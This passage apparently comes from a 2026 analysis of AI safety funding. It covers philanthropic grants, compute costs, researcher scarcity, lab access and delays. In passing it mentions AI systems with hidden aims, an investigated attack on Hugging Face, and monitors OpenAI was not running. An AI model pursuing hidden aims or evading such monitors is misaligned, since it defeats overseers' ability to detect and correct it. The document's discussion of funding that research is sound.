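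Companies have also moved people away from safety. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up a group of six or seven people who had worked on safe and trustworthy AI, and that the group's former head became chief futurist. The change was small compared with the later security effort, and a team's name is weak evidence of how much safety work a company does.

Independent research depends mostly on philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That projection covers all causes, and nobody has promised a particular share to AI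 safety.

Stan sees a conflict here, because funding for independent scrutiny of the laboratories would increasingly depend on the laboratories' value. An evaluator whose report lowered a company's share price could reduce its own future funding. Government grants would avoid this conflict, though the official who awards them may have other reasons to favour a national company.

### Whether money is what holds the research back

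More money would help most clearly with computing costs. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, agents for 1,000 safety researchers would cost about $150 million at the lower rate and $1.75 billion at the higher rate, which is nearly as much as all the grants expected for the year.

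A single investigation can be expensive too. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The upper figure is more than 40% of Redwood's grant. To do this kind of work often, independent groups would need either far more money or free computing from the companies they examine.

Agents might also make up for the shortage of researchers. Anthropic was working on automated alignment researchers by August 2026. If such agents could design good experiments and interpret the results, funders could pay for more research without finding more researchers. METR's experience is a reason to doubt that they can, since models designed no useful evaluations for it and its agents were often unreliable at analysing records. Funders can already pay for many more experiments, but people still have to decide which are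 worth running.

Those people are scarce. Grants were on course to more than triple in 2026, while the number of technical safety researchers had been growing by about 21% a year. The OpenAI Foundation had two staff members to oversee about $250 million. Higher salaries could attract people from other areas of AI, and laboratories could reassign their own experts, as they did after the attack. But experts in making models faster would need time to learn how to test whether models are deceptive.

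Even well-funded researchers need access to the models. The UK AI Security Institute has more money than most independent evaluators, but it could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A donor could pay for a secure test facility, but only the laboratory can decide to connect its models.

Money can shorten some delays. A test that takes 200 days with 1,000 copies of an agent would take 20 days with 10,000 copies, though the extra copies wouldn't make the test more varied. A larger budget also can't speed up changes in people's behaviour, such as the way Claude Code's users came to trust it over months.

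New money may also take years to produce results. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a record of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that funding and researchers' attention tend to come years apart. This is modest evidence, since it is a single dataset and one person chose which events to include. But even a two-year delay would matter, because the length of task that models can complete would grow 64-fold in that time if it kept doubling every four months.

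Some safety research would also bring new agents into use sooner. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adoption, so solving those problems would help companies sell more agents. This is a benefit if the agents really are safer, but the gap could stay the same size if customers responded to each improvement by giving agents more access and less supervision. Research on detecting hidden aims or measuring rare failures carries less of this risk than research on making agents follow instructions, because agents that follow instructions better are also better products.

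The main obstacle varies by problem. The Singapore Consensus treats protection against AI-generated images of child abuse as comparatively mature science, held back mainly by a lack of common standards and adoption. Research money could make more difference to the problem of hidden aims in AI systems, because nobody yet has a reliable way to rule them out.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent accidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives and accountability to use what researchers already know. For example, OpenAI had monitors that it was not running before the Hugging Face attack.
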